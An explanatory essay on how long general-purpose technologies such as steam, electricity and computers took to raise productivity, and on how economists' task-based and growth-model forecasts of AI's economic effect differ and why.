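James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but for decades many factory owners had no good reason to buy one. Water wheels were cheap, and steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830. A steam engine in a typical Lancashire mill cost as much to run in 1830 as in 1800. Costs fell once engineers could build boilers strong enough for high-pressure steam, which cut coal consumption from 12.5 pounds in Watt's engines to 5 for the same work. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of the country's steam power.

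A contribution of 0.38 points was still a large part of growth at the time. Crafts's figures imply that British output per worker grew by about 0.4% a year between 1780 and 1831 and by 1.15% between 1831 and 1873, and steam accounts for roughly a third of that acceleration. His estimates leave out spillovers, the gains from other people reorganising their work or inventing things because steam was available. He thinks these were negligible before 1850 but may have been much more important afterwards, so including them could increase steam's estimated contribution but would not date it any earlier.

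### Electricity

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) made the dynamo, a machine that generates electric current, the standard example of a slow technology. Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881. At the end of the 1880s, electric motors supplied less than 0.5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). Their share was about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904. It passed half only around 1919 and reached nearly 80% by 1929.

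In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces how American industry moved from this system to a separate electric motor on each machine between 1880 and 1930. At a halfway stage, owners added electric motors that each turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines, and they kept much of the old layout.

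The large gains from electricity came when factories put a motor on every machine. Without drive shafts, an owner could put up a light, single-storey building, arrange the machines in the order the work required, and stop one without stopping the rest.

Owners were slow to do this mainly because their old factories still worked, and scrapping them would have lost money. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, as large regional utilities replaced generators in individual plants. In the 1920s, companies invested heavily in new factories. Total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather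 than separate inventions in a few industries.

Electricity was one of several common causes of the surge. The First World War and then the laws of 1921 and 1924 ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages rose, relative to prices, to 50–70% above their level a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to reorganise work, whatever powered their machines. Henry Ford's assembly line was also spreading. David and Wright think these changes and electrification reinforced one another.

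Electricity and the internal combustion engine together accounted for 30% of productivity growth across the American economy from 1899 to 1941, according to a study summarised by the think tank ITIF (2018). David puts total factor productivity growth at about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966. If the study used a similar measure, the two technologies together contributed about 0.4 percentage points a year. ITIF thinks the 30% is probably too low, because the historical data cover only some of the technologies' uses.

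### Computers

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David argued that anyone who remembered the dynamo should have expected this. Computers provided 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. By that measure, they were about as widespread in the late 1980s as electric motors had been in factories around 1900, with most of the reorganisation still ahead.

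Productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s. Crafts reworked estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel so that the contribution of computers, software and telecommunications equipment could be compared with that of steam. Output per hour in American business grew by 1.54% a year in 1991–1995 and by 2.43% in 1996–2001. Computing's contribution rose from 0.87 to 1.79 percentage points, and this increase was slightly more than the whole acceleration.

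| Technology | Period | Points a year added to growth in output per worker or hour | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 | Watt's patent (1769) |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 | Steam draws level with water power in 1830 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 | First main railway lines |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 | High-pressure engines spread |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 | Railway investment slows |
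| Electricity and internal combustion, United States | 1899–1941 | about 0.4 (rough, for total factor productivity) | Electric motors go from 5% of factory power to nearly 80% by 1929 |
| Computers, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 | Personal computers; Solow's remark (1987) |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 | |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 | The internet boom |

In the period when Solow made his remark, computers were already adding 0.68 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour. That was half of the total, and more than steam contributed at its peak. Crafts suggests that the true paradox may be that people expected so much of computers. Part of the gap between computers and steam is statistical, because modern American price indices adjust for improvements in the quality of computers and the data on steam engines include no such adjustment. Crafts estimates that this adds a little under 0.2 points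 to the figure for computers, too little to close the gap.

Economists expect AI that can do most human work to raise growth by roughly as much as the spread of office computers and the internet did in the late 1990s. If AI outperforms people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist in Karger and colleagues' study expects growth only 0.8 percentage points above the overall forecast. Productivity growth rose by 0.9 points in the late 1990s. The comparison slightly understates AI's expected effect on productivity, because the economists also expect fewer people to work if AI progresses rapidly, so growth in output per worker would have to rise by more than 0.8 points. The earlier boom lasted only about a decade and was over by the mid-2000s.

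### The productivity J-curve

A company that buys computers also has to retrain its staff, redesign its procedures and try out new products. National statistics record the computer purchase but miss much of this other investment. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows that this omission makes productivity growth look too low at first and too high later.

Suppose a company has 100 workers, each of whom makes goods worth 1 a year. It takes 5 of them off production for three years to redesign the business around a new technology. Each year's redesign work is worth 5 and earns a 20% return, or 1 a year, from the following year on.

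| Year | Goods produced | Redesign work, which the statistics miss | Full output | Measured productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 95 | 5 | 100 | 95 |
| 2 | 96 | 5 | 101 | 96 |
| 3 | 97 | 5 | 102 | 97 |
| 4 | 103 | 0 | 103 | 103 |

Measured productivity falls by 5% in year 1, although the workers are producing as much as before. It rises by 6% in year 4 without any new invention that year. The company is better off, but the extra 3 is a return on the 15 it invested. An accountant who had recorded that investment would treat the 3 as income from capital and find total factor productivity unchanged throughout. If the new technology also made the workers more efficient, that gain would be additional.

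Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting such investment in computer hardware and software would put US total factor productivity 15.9% above its official level at the end of 2017. A 2018 version of their paper put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004. Together, the estimates suggest that official figures were still understating growth decades after the personal computer arrived, by about 0.3 points a year over those thirteen years.

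That is possible if companies kept increasing their uncounted investment, but this possibility makes the theory hard to refute. The J-curve predicts a long stretch of weak productivity growth, which a disappointing technology would also produce. To tell the two apart, economists have to estimate the value of retraining and redesign, which companies rarely sell, and the answer depends heavily on the method they use.

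### Are the delays getting shorter?

Crafts estimates that the main productivity gains from steam came about 80 years after Watt's engine, and that those from electricity took about 40 years. For computers, the delay was about 25 years, counting from the first microprocessor in 1971. If this trend continued, the delay for AI would be 10 or 15 years.

The series of delays depends on where one starts counting. Counting from Thomas Newcomen's working steam engine of 1712 would make steam's delay nearly 140 years. The computer's delay would be 45 years if it began with the first commercial sales around 1951, slightly longer than electricity's. The end points are also uncertain. The published version of *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) places steam's peak effect about a hundred years after Watt. AI's count could likewise start with the research of the 1950s or with the release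 of ChatGPT in 2022.

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) offers better evidence that technologies now spread faster, because it covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries rather than just steam, electricity and computers. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the delay was shorter for newer technologies.

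But a technology can be adopted long before it raises productivity much. The United States had central power stations in 1881, but its factories did not see the main benefit until the 1920s. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies, but falling further behind in how much they used them. Shorter adoption lags are therefore a good reason to expect AI to reach most countries quickly, but a weaker reason to expect it to raise productivity soon. *AI as Normal Technology* expects the productivity gains to take decades, by analogy with the electrification of factories.

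### Why did growth stay at 2%?

American income per head has grown by an average of about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century. Electricity, cars and the internet all arrived in that time. Silver counts each as a technology of the century, yet none lifted the long-run trend.

The most likely explanation is that growth would have slowed without them. The gains from any technology run out. A factory, for example, can replace its shafts with motors only once. Suppose that electricity supplies 0.5 points of the 2% and then fades. Growth falls to 1.5% unless something else, such as computers, supplies the missing 0.5 points, in which case it stays at 2% and a chart of it shows no change. Yet over a century, growth of 2% a year makes people about seven times richer, while 1.5% makes them only about four and a half times richer.

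Crafts warns that growth accounting measures a technology's share of the growth that took place, not how much slower growth would have been without that technology, which depends on what people would have invested in instead.

Some American evidence supports this explanation. David reports that total factor productivity, adjusted for the changing quality of labour and capital, grew by about 1.4% a year until 1966 and by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. The slower period came after electrification had finished and before computers made up much of the country's equipment. Income per head kept growing largely because more women took paid jobs and companies kept investing. David points out that productivity growth weakened further in the late 1980s and early 1990s, long after the oil shocks of the 1970s, which makes those shocks a less likely explanation for the slump.

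Britain is a less helpful case because it may not have had a similar lull. Some economists have described one in the late nineteenth century, between steam and electricity, and blamed it on the exhaustion of steam. Crafts doubts that the economy as a whole had a lull, and finds that the waning of steam could have reduced total factor productivity growth by only about 0.1 percentage points.

If this explanation is right, AI could be a technology of the century even if growth stays near 2%, since it might be making up for another source of growth that has run out. A lasting rise well above 2% would be more informative, because no technology of the century has produced one in the United States.

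### How often do such technologies arrive?

Silver's rule allows for one technology of the century every hundred years, which can be checked against historians' lists of general-purpose technologies. The best-known list, in *Economic Transformations* (2005) by Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, has 24 entries, from the domestication of plants some 11,000 years ago to nanotechnology. That averages about one every 450 years, but 13 of them date from between Watt's patent and the end of the twentieth century, or one every 18 years. Seven are from the twentieth century alone: the motor vehicle, the aeroplane, mass production, the computer, lean production, the internet and biotechnology.

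A kind of technology that arrives every 18 years is closer to a technology of the decade than of the century. David and Wright made a similar complaint about an earlier list by the same three economists. They doubted that history had been long enough for so many separate revolutions, and suggested treating some entries as branches of others, such as the railway as an application of steam.

A strict list might contain only steam, electricity and computers. That is an average of one every 86 years since Watt's patent, which is close to Silver's rule. Some economic historians would also remove steam, because it spread so gradually. If such technologies arrived at random, the chance of at least one in a given decade would be about four times as high on the long list (about 43%) as on the strict one (about 11%).

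Neither figure is the probability that AI belongs on the list, because the lists record mostly successes. A fair base rate would also include technologies that people expected to transform the economy but that did not, such as nuclear power, which some people once thought would make electricity too cheap to meter. Nanotechnology made the list in 2005, but two decades later few people would rank it with electricity.

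### The two revolutions

Most of the technologies on these lists changed what people produced and how they lived without permanently changing how fast the economy grew. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) distinguishes them from two larger events: the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. He argues that general-purpose technologies typically transform economies, armies and politics, but gradually and unevenly. He thinks AI is beginning to emerge as one of these technologies, and that it would resemble the two revolutions only if it eventually replaced human labour in most domains.

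The agricultural and industrial revolutions both changed the rate at which economies normally grow. On rough estimates, the human population doubled about every two thousand years after farming spread, much faster than before. British GDP grew by 0.6% a year in 1760–1780 and by 2.4% a year in 1831–1873, so its doubling time fell from about 116 years to 29.

A rough base rate can be estimated for such events too. Four of the 24 entries on Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's list (17%) are closely tied to the two revolutions: the domestication of plants, the domestication of animals, the steam engine and the factory system. Counting each revolution once gives 8%, and on the strict list of three technologies, steam alone gives 33%. The LEAP experts' 35% for level 9 or above is slightly higher than the highest of these, but Silver's level 9 also includes the printing press, which did not change the growth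 regime.

Growth figures would have been little help in recognising the Industrial Revolution while it was happening. Between 1780 and 1831, British total factor productivity grew by only 0.3% a year, and steam contributed almost nothing. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the essence of that revolution was a new method of invention rather than rapid short-run productivity growth. Even with perfect statistics, an economist in 1800 could have concluded that steam hardly mattered, unless she also noticed that people were getting better at inventing things.

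## Why do estimates of AI's productivity effect differ so widely?

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual productivity growth over the next ten years range from less than 0.1 percentage points to more than 1. Most of them use the same formula but put different values into its three or four inputs. Economists estimate how much of the economy's work AI could help with, how much of that would be worth handing over, and how much money it would save. They build their forecasts up from individual tasks because nobody has the kind of information about AI's next ten years that historians have about steam and electricity, where they know roughly how many engines and motors people bought and what each one saved.

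### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's 0.07 points

The formula comes from Hulten's theorem. If an economy spends $100 a year on production, including $5 on bookkeeping, and bookkeeping becomes 20% cheaper, the same output costs $99. Productivity has risen by about 1%, which is bookkeeping's share of the economy (5%) multiplied by the saving (20%). The gain for the whole economy is the sum of each task's share multiplied by the saving on that task. This approximation works best for small savings, because people change what they buy when something becomes much cheaper.

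For AI, the calculation looks like this:

gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks AI could help with × share of those worth handing to AI × saving on labour × labour's share of the cost.

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, took the inputs from other people's research. Eloundou and colleagues had rated thousands of work tasks by whether AI could help with them, and weighting their ratings by wages gave him 20% of American labour tasks. Svanberg and colleagues had studied computer vision, software that interprets images, and found that firms could profitably use it for 23% of the tasks it could in principle do. For the rest, it would cost more than it saved. Acemoglu put the saving on labour at 27%, the average from an experiment on professional writing and a study of customer service. Since labour is only part of the cost of a task, this became a saving of 14.4%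 on the whole:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066.

Total factor productivity would therefore be 0.66% higher after ten years, a gain of roughly 0.07 percentage points a year. The first two inputs matter most, because together they imply that AI will affect only 4.6% of the economy's tasks. Even if AI did those tasks at no cost, the formula would give a gain of only 4.6% over the decade.

Acemoglu then lowers his estimate because the studies he used covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, since success is clearly defined. He expects smaller gains on tasks that depend heavily on context. He classes at most 73% of the exposed tasks as easy and assumes that the hard ones will bring a quarter of the gain. This lowers his estimate of productivity growth to about 80% of the original figure (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25), or 0.53% over ten years. GDP would rise somewhat more, by 0.9% to 1.6%, depending on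 how much firms invest.

### Changing one input at a time

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept Acemoglu's formula but reassessed the research behind each input. Their estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a central estimate of 0.68, nearly ten times his.

*Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), applies a version of the formula to each industry separately. It estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the United States. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a policy research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035. That is about 0.15 points a year, between Acemoglu's estimate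 and the OECD's.

The table shows how changing Acemoglu's inputs one at a time produces each of the other estimates. It starts from the draft that Aghion and Bunel used, in which labour made up 57% of costs and the ten-year gain was about 0.7%. Because the inputs multiply, the order of the steps doesn't affect how much each one contributes. In rows marked "remainder", the factor is whatever is needed to reach the published figure.

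| Estimate | Input changed | Change | Multiplies result by | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, draft | – | – | – | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel, central | Tasks AI could help with | 19.9% to 60% | 3.0 | 0.21 |
| | Share worth handing to AI | 23% to 50% | 2.2 | 0.46 |
| | Saving on labour | 27% to 40% | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| OECD 2024, low | Saving on each task | 27% to 30% | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| | Share of cost the saving applies to | 57% to 100% | 1.8 | 0.14 |
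| | Tasks AI could help with, and links between industries | Remainder | 1.8 | 0.25 |
| OECD 2024, high (from OECD low) | Share of firms using AI | 23% to 40% | 1.7 | 0.43 |
| | More capable AI software | Remainder | 1.4 | 0.60 |
| Penn Wharton | Tasks AI could help with | 19.9% to 40% | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| | Everything else | Remainder | 1.1 | 0.15 |

In proportional terms, about half of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's comes from the share of tasks AI could help with. Aghion and Bunel use 60%, from a study of the abilities that jobs require, whereas the two studies that rated tasks one by one found 18.5% and 19.9%. They also assume that this share of tasks is similar to the share of GDP. Raising the share is the weakest of their three changes, although it contributes the most to the gap. Without it, their estimate would be about 0.23 percentage points a year.

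Acemoglu's critics have a better case on the share of tasks worth handing over to AI. His 23% comes from a study by Svanberg and colleagues and reflects the cost of computer vision at the time. Computing has been getting cheaper by about 22% a year. Svanberg and colleagues project that the share would reach around 50% if that continues for ten years, and about 80% if costs halve every year. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* describes the 23% as what firms could profitably automate within ten years, but that is hard to reconcile with these projections. Even allowing for further falls in chip prices, though, Acemoglu concluded that the total gain would be only about 0.9%.

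The disagreement about savings is partly about which studies to trust. Aghion and Bunel include an experiment in which programmers using AI were 56% more productive. Acemoglu excludes it from his main estimate because he doubts that gains that large would apply broadly. Aghion and Bunel also use a higher figure for customer service, where workers with an AI assistant were 14% more productive in the first month and about 25% more productive after three months. The later figure is probably the better guide to a ten-year effect.

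### The OECD and Penn Wharton figures

Filippucci and colleagues get their largest increase over Acemoglu by applying the saving from AI to the whole cost of a task, while he applies it only to labour costs. This choice nearly doubles the estimate, though it reflects no disagreement about AI itself. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) gives the reason for it, which is that a worker who finishes sooner also frees up the computer and the office space. This is sensible where firms can give up the space or put the computer to other use, but less so where they can't.

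Filippucci, Gal and Schief use the share of firms that will use AI regularly in ten years, rather than the share of tasks worth automating. *Miracle or Myth?* (2025), their presentation of the same work, sets this share at 23% in the low scenario and 40% in the high one, based on how quickly firms took up electricity, computers and the internet. The low figure matches Svanberg and colleagues' 23% only by coincidence, since the two measure different things. A firm that uses AI may use it for only some of the tasks where it would be profitable, and there may be many such tasks in firms that haven't adopted it.

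The industry-by-industry approach includes two effects that a single multiplication leaves out. The first raises the total gain, because cheaper accounting, for example, also lowers costs for the factories and shops that buy accounting services. The second, the Baumol effect, reduces it. As an industry becomes more productive, its prices fall and its share of the economy can shrink, so later improvements in it count for less. In the United States between 1995 and 2007, productivity in computer and electronics manufacturing rose by around 800%, while its share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%. The same effect could limit the gains from AI if it transforms finance and software but does little for construction or nursing.

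The OECD's later estimates have a higher upper end. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) forecasts that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to output per worker in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan. Total factor productivity rises about two-thirds as much, so the American range for it is roughly 0.3 to 0.9 points. The study assumes that up to about 60% of American firms will use AI by 2034. Raising that share from 40% to 60% would by itself increase a gain of 0.6 points to 0.9. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), a journal article based on 65 American industries, also gives 0.9 points as its upper figure.

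*AI Meets Trade*, the OECD's newest multi-country estimate, published in March 2026, estimates that AI will add 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year to growth in output per worker across OECD and G20 countries if it spreads as fast as computers and the internet did. The United States is near the top of that range. The gains would be about 50% larger on average if AI spread as fast as mobile phones, and about 40% smaller if it spread as slowly as electricity. This is a working paper and doesn't necessarily represent the OECD's official view. The US Congressional Budget Office also expects AI to raise productivity modestly over the decade, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*.

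Arnon's estimate resembles Acemoglu's, except that he thinks AI could substantially affect 40% of current GDP, twice the share Acemoglu assumes. He also forecasts beyond ten years and expects the gains to slow, with AI raising productivity by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. In the long run, he expects AI to add less than 0.04 percentage points a year to growth. Aghion and Bunel likewise expect the gains from automating existing work to stop once the whole economy has adopted AI.

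Estimates based on how people actually use AI can be higher still. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post comparing the methods, reports that Anthropic applied the same framework to conversations with its Claude models and got 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. This estimate should count for less than the OECD's, because Anthropic sells Claude and people presumably use it most for the tasks where it helps most. Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, started from firms' investment in software, data and research instead of from tasks. His central estimate, in a lecture summary published by MS2Discovery, is as much as 1 point a year of output per worker in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe. The US figure is close to the top of the OECD's range, which is mildly reassuring because his method doesn't use the exposure ratings.

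### In defence of small numbers

Acemoglu's best argument is that the formula forces people who expect a large effect to explain where it will come from. He quotes a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would add 1.5 points a year to American productivity growth. If that means output per worker, it requires about 1 point a year of total factor productivity growth, or 10% over the decade. With Acemoglu's saving of about 15% on each affected task, AI would have to affect about 65% of all the work in the economy, while he estimates 4.6%. With Aghion and Bunel's higher saving of 23%, it would still have to affect 44%. Anyone who believes AI will affect that much work needs a better argument than that it is improving very fast.

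The savings found in experiments may also overstate those in the economy as a whole. Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that experiments usually involve narrow, well-defined tasks, and that researchers prompt participants to use AI and often train them first. Ordinary workers choose whether to use it, and much of their work is less well defined. Partly for this reason, Filippucci and colleagues chose a 30% saving, although some experiments had found gains above 50%.

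But only one of the method's four main inputs, the savings, comes from real workers doing real tasks. The exposure figure comes from ratings of what AI could do, and the index Acemoglu used was produced with help from GPT-4, an AI model OpenAI released in 2023. The 23% comes from a cost model for image software, which he applies to systems that mostly handle text. The assumption that hard tasks bring a quarter of the gain is, as he acknowledges, speculative. Two of the four inputs are therefore informed guesses, and those two account for most of the gap between his estimate and Aghion and Bunel's.

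*Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt them. Exposure alone explained 14% of the variation in AI use between occupations. An index that also included workers' productivity relative to their pay, and the cost of using AI, explained almost 60%. The two measures differed substantially for about 30% of workers. Multiplying an exposure score by a single percentage for the whole economy is therefore a crude way to predict where firms will use AI, though these results don't show whether 0.07 is too low or too high.

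### What the formula leaves out

Acemoglu lists four ways AI can raise productivity and includes two in his main estimate, taking over tasks and helping people do tasks better. He leaves out improvements to work that machines already do, because he thinks generative AI affects different tasks from those automated by earlier technology. He discusses the new tasks AI could create but keeps them out of the main estimate. He also sets aside AI's effect on scientific research, since he doesn't expect it to produce large advances within ten years.

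The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* complains that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but excludes the most important parts. That is a fair criticism of how people quote his 0.66% estimate, and to some extent of his paper. Acemoglu calls the estimate an upper bound, while the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) describes it as deliberately conservative. Both can be right, because the estimate is generous about two effects and counts the others as zero.

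Leaving out new tasks seems the most serious omission in a ten-year forecast. Acemoglu's definition of new tasks includes reorganising production, which gave American factories most of their gains from electricity. An economist applying his formula to electric motors in 1900 would have counted the savings from cheaper power but missed the gains from single-storey factories. Acemoglu replies that some new tasks do harm, such as making deepfakes or designing addictive apps. He cites research suggesting that social media raises revenue by $53 per user each month while leaving people $19 worse off. At that ratio, AI could add 2% to GDP through such activities while reducing welfare by 0.72%. This is a good reason not to treat every new product as a benefit, but it doesn't justify leaving out the useful ones. His argument also concerns welfare, whereas the other estimates are of productivity.

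Another common objection is that these forecasts hold AI's abilities fixed. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, note that the low estimates consider only models such as GPT-4 and not future ones. Acemoglu says that his exposure figures allow for expected improvements in related technology, including software built around language models. Filippucci and colleagues' high scenario does the same. But both allow only for better software around a 2023 model, and a better model could take on tasks that the old one couldn't do with any software.

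The economists Jones and Tonetti raise a more basic problem: forecasts that assume a fixed saving per task miss how the saving grows over time. A firm automates a task as soon as a machine costs no more than a worker, so at first it saves nothing. The savings come later because machines improve faster than people do, by at least 3 percentage points a year in Jones and Tonetti's data. After ten years at that rate, the task costs about 26% less than it would have with a worker, and after twenty years about 45% less. In Hulten's formula this growth has a limit, because automating a task can't save more than the task's whole cost, so the number of tasks automated matters a lot in the long run.

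Aghion and Bunel leave out research too, so they regard their estimate as a lower bound. But they also note that a few large companies already control much of the computing power and data that AI requires, and could use that position to keep out new competitors and slow the gains.

### Which inputs are out of date?

The exposure ratings are the most out of date, because they describe what language models could do in 2023. O'Neill and colleagues cite a test of ten kinds of mental ability on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. A test score doesn't translate directly into a share of the economy's work, but it would be surprising if the share exposed to AI were still 20%.

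The 23% is also out of date, because computing has become cheaper since Svanberg and colleagues did their study. Replacing it with 50% and changing nothing else raises Acemoglu's estimate from 0.07 to 0.15 points a year.

The evidence on savings has shifted less clearly. Filippucci and colleagues cite a 2025 study of legal work that found gains of 34% to 140%, far above Acemoglu's 27%. But law is only one profession, and Imas's doubts about experiments apply to this study as much as to the others. Newer models do not directly affect labour's share of costs, or whether saving labour also saves equipment.

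Acemoglu has revised his estimate at least once, slightly downwards. *Marginal Revolution's The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about the April 2024 draft, quotes a ten-year productivity gain of 0.71%, or 0.55% after allowing for hard tasks. The journal version, which appeared online by October, lowered these figures to 0.66% and 0.53%. Karger and colleagues still cited him for about 0.07 percentage points a year in March 2026, which suggests he had not replaced the estimate by then. He told MIT, "I don't think we should belittle 0.5 percent in 10 years."

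Because his inputs are old, his estimate of 0.07 now looks too low even for the two effects he set out to measure. The OECD's range of about 0.3 to 0.9 points is a better guide to what AI could add by speeding up existing work, although the lower half of that range relies on the same ageing exposure ratings and the upper half assumes fast adoption.

### Where the estimates fall on Silver's scale

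Aghion and Bunel also made a forecast by analogy, which gives a rough way to convert these figures into Silver's levels. They found that productivity growth rose by 0.8 points a year in the United States when computers and the internet spread, and by 1.3 points in Europe when electricity did. The internet and electricity are both at level 8. With Silver's tenfold steps, an invention at level 7 would add around 0.1 points a year, and one at level 9 would add around 10.

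| Estimate | Points a year | Level, if the estimate is right |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 7 (technology of the decade) |
| Penn Wharton | 0.15 | 7 |
| OECD | 0.25 to 0.9 | Upper 7 to 8 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.07 to 1.24, central 0.68 | 7 to 8, central 8 (technology of the century) |

The conversion is very rough. The two historical figures are for output per worker and most of the others are for total factor productivity, though that difference is too small to move an estimate by a whole level. Timing is a much bigger problem. Steam added 0.01 points a year in the late eighteenth century, so this method would have rated it about a 6, the same level as the video recorder. Even an accurate ten-year estimate can be a poor guide to the total impact of a technology that needs fifty years to have its full effect, or to effects that productivity figures don't record.

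None of the estimates comes near level 9, and none could with these inputs. Even if AI helped with every task in the economy, every use were worthwhile, and each one brought Aghion and Bunel's full saving of 23%, the gain would be about 2.3 percentage points a year. Anyone who expects AI to affect growth as much as agriculture did must be counting on something these calculations leave out, most obviously that AI will speed up research.

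## Could AI raise growth beyond anything on record?

The task-based estimates treat AI as a tool that makes existing work cheaper. People who expect explosive growth of 30% a year or more think AI could do two things that steam, electricity and computers never did: replace human labour in general, so that the number of workers would no longer limit economic output, and take over research, including the research that produces better AI.

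Tom Davidson set out this case in a 2021 report, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed the arguments for and against it in 2023. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu give explosive growth by 2100 roughly even odds if someone develops AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. Erdil and Besiroglu also accept that regulation, physical limits or trouble controlling the systems could prevent it. In the models of accelerating growth that Trammell and Korinek review, AI automates both production and research. Automating only one has much weaker effects.

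### Replacing workers

In today's economy, extra machines bring diminishing returns because people have to run them. A farmer's second tractor adds less than the first. If machines could do every task, a new machine wouldn't need a worker, and doubling the number of machines would double output. Growth would then depend on how much of that output people reinvested:

growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation.

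Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that people invest 20% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and capital is worth two and a half years of output, so each unit of capital produces 0.4 units of output a year. If machines could produce as much per unit of capital without any human workers, the economy would grow by 0.20 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year, which is an ordinary rate.

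For growth to reach 30%, each unit of capital would have to produce about 4.4 times as much, or people would have to invest nearly nine-tenths of what they produce. In Jones and Tonetti's model, full automation leads to explosive growth because the machines also keep improving, which raises the growth rate year after year. How fast they improve depends on research.

### The idea-production equation

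Economists describe research with an equation for how quickly new ideas appear. In the notation of Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, it is

new ideas per year = *δ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*).

- ***A*** is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology.
- ***R*** is research effort, meaning the number of researchers, human or artificial, adjusted for how much they get done.
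- ***λ*** measures how much researchers duplicate one another's work. At 1 there is no duplication. At 0.5, four times as many researchers produce only twice as many ideas.
- ***β*** measures how much harder ideas become to find as people use up the easy ones.
- ***δ*** is a constant that sets the overall pace.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology, which is *δR*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. If the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows toward zero because *A* keeps rising in the denominator. Jones and Tonetti use values equivalent to *λ* = 1 and *β* = 3, so each doubling of technology requires eight times the research effort to keep growth steady. Equivalently, research effort has to grow by 3% a year for technology to grow by 1% a year. Countries have so far achieved this by devoting more and more resources to research.

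AI could make research effort grow by itself. A more efficient program lets the same computer chips run more artificial researchers, and those researchers can look for an even more efficient program. If research effort rises in proportion to *A*^*η*, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*λη* − *β*). Progress therefore accelerates when the ratio *λη*/*β*, usually called the returns to research and written *r*, is above 1, and slows when it is below 1.

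The table shows what different values of *r* would mean if *β* were 1 and the first doubling of technology took a year.

| *r* | Months taken by each doubling | Time for five doublings (32-fold progress) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 31 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | 11 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 2.8 years |

In the last row, the doublings come so fast that technology becomes infinite after 41 months. That can't happen in reality, so some limit that the equation leaves out would have to slow the doublings before then. We can't tell from the equation how much progress would come before that limit.

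Feedback below the threshold can still matter a great deal. At *r* = 0.5, progress keeps slowing down, but the first 32-fold improvement arrives twenty years sooner than it would without feedback. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work on the subject focuses on the explosive case, also accepts that self-improving AI could advance in important ways without an explosion.

### Output that pays for research

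Better AI can also speed up research indirectly, by making the economy richer so that it can spend more on laboratories and chips. GATE, a 2025 model from the research group Epoch AI, includes this loop. In GATE, investors buy computing power. More computing power and better software let AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more computing power.

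GATE's results depend largely on two inputs. One is how much computing power it takes to automate the tasks people still do. The less it takes, the sooner the loop starts and the more investors are willing to spend at the start. The other is how far an abundance of automated work can make up for a shortage of work that isn't automated.

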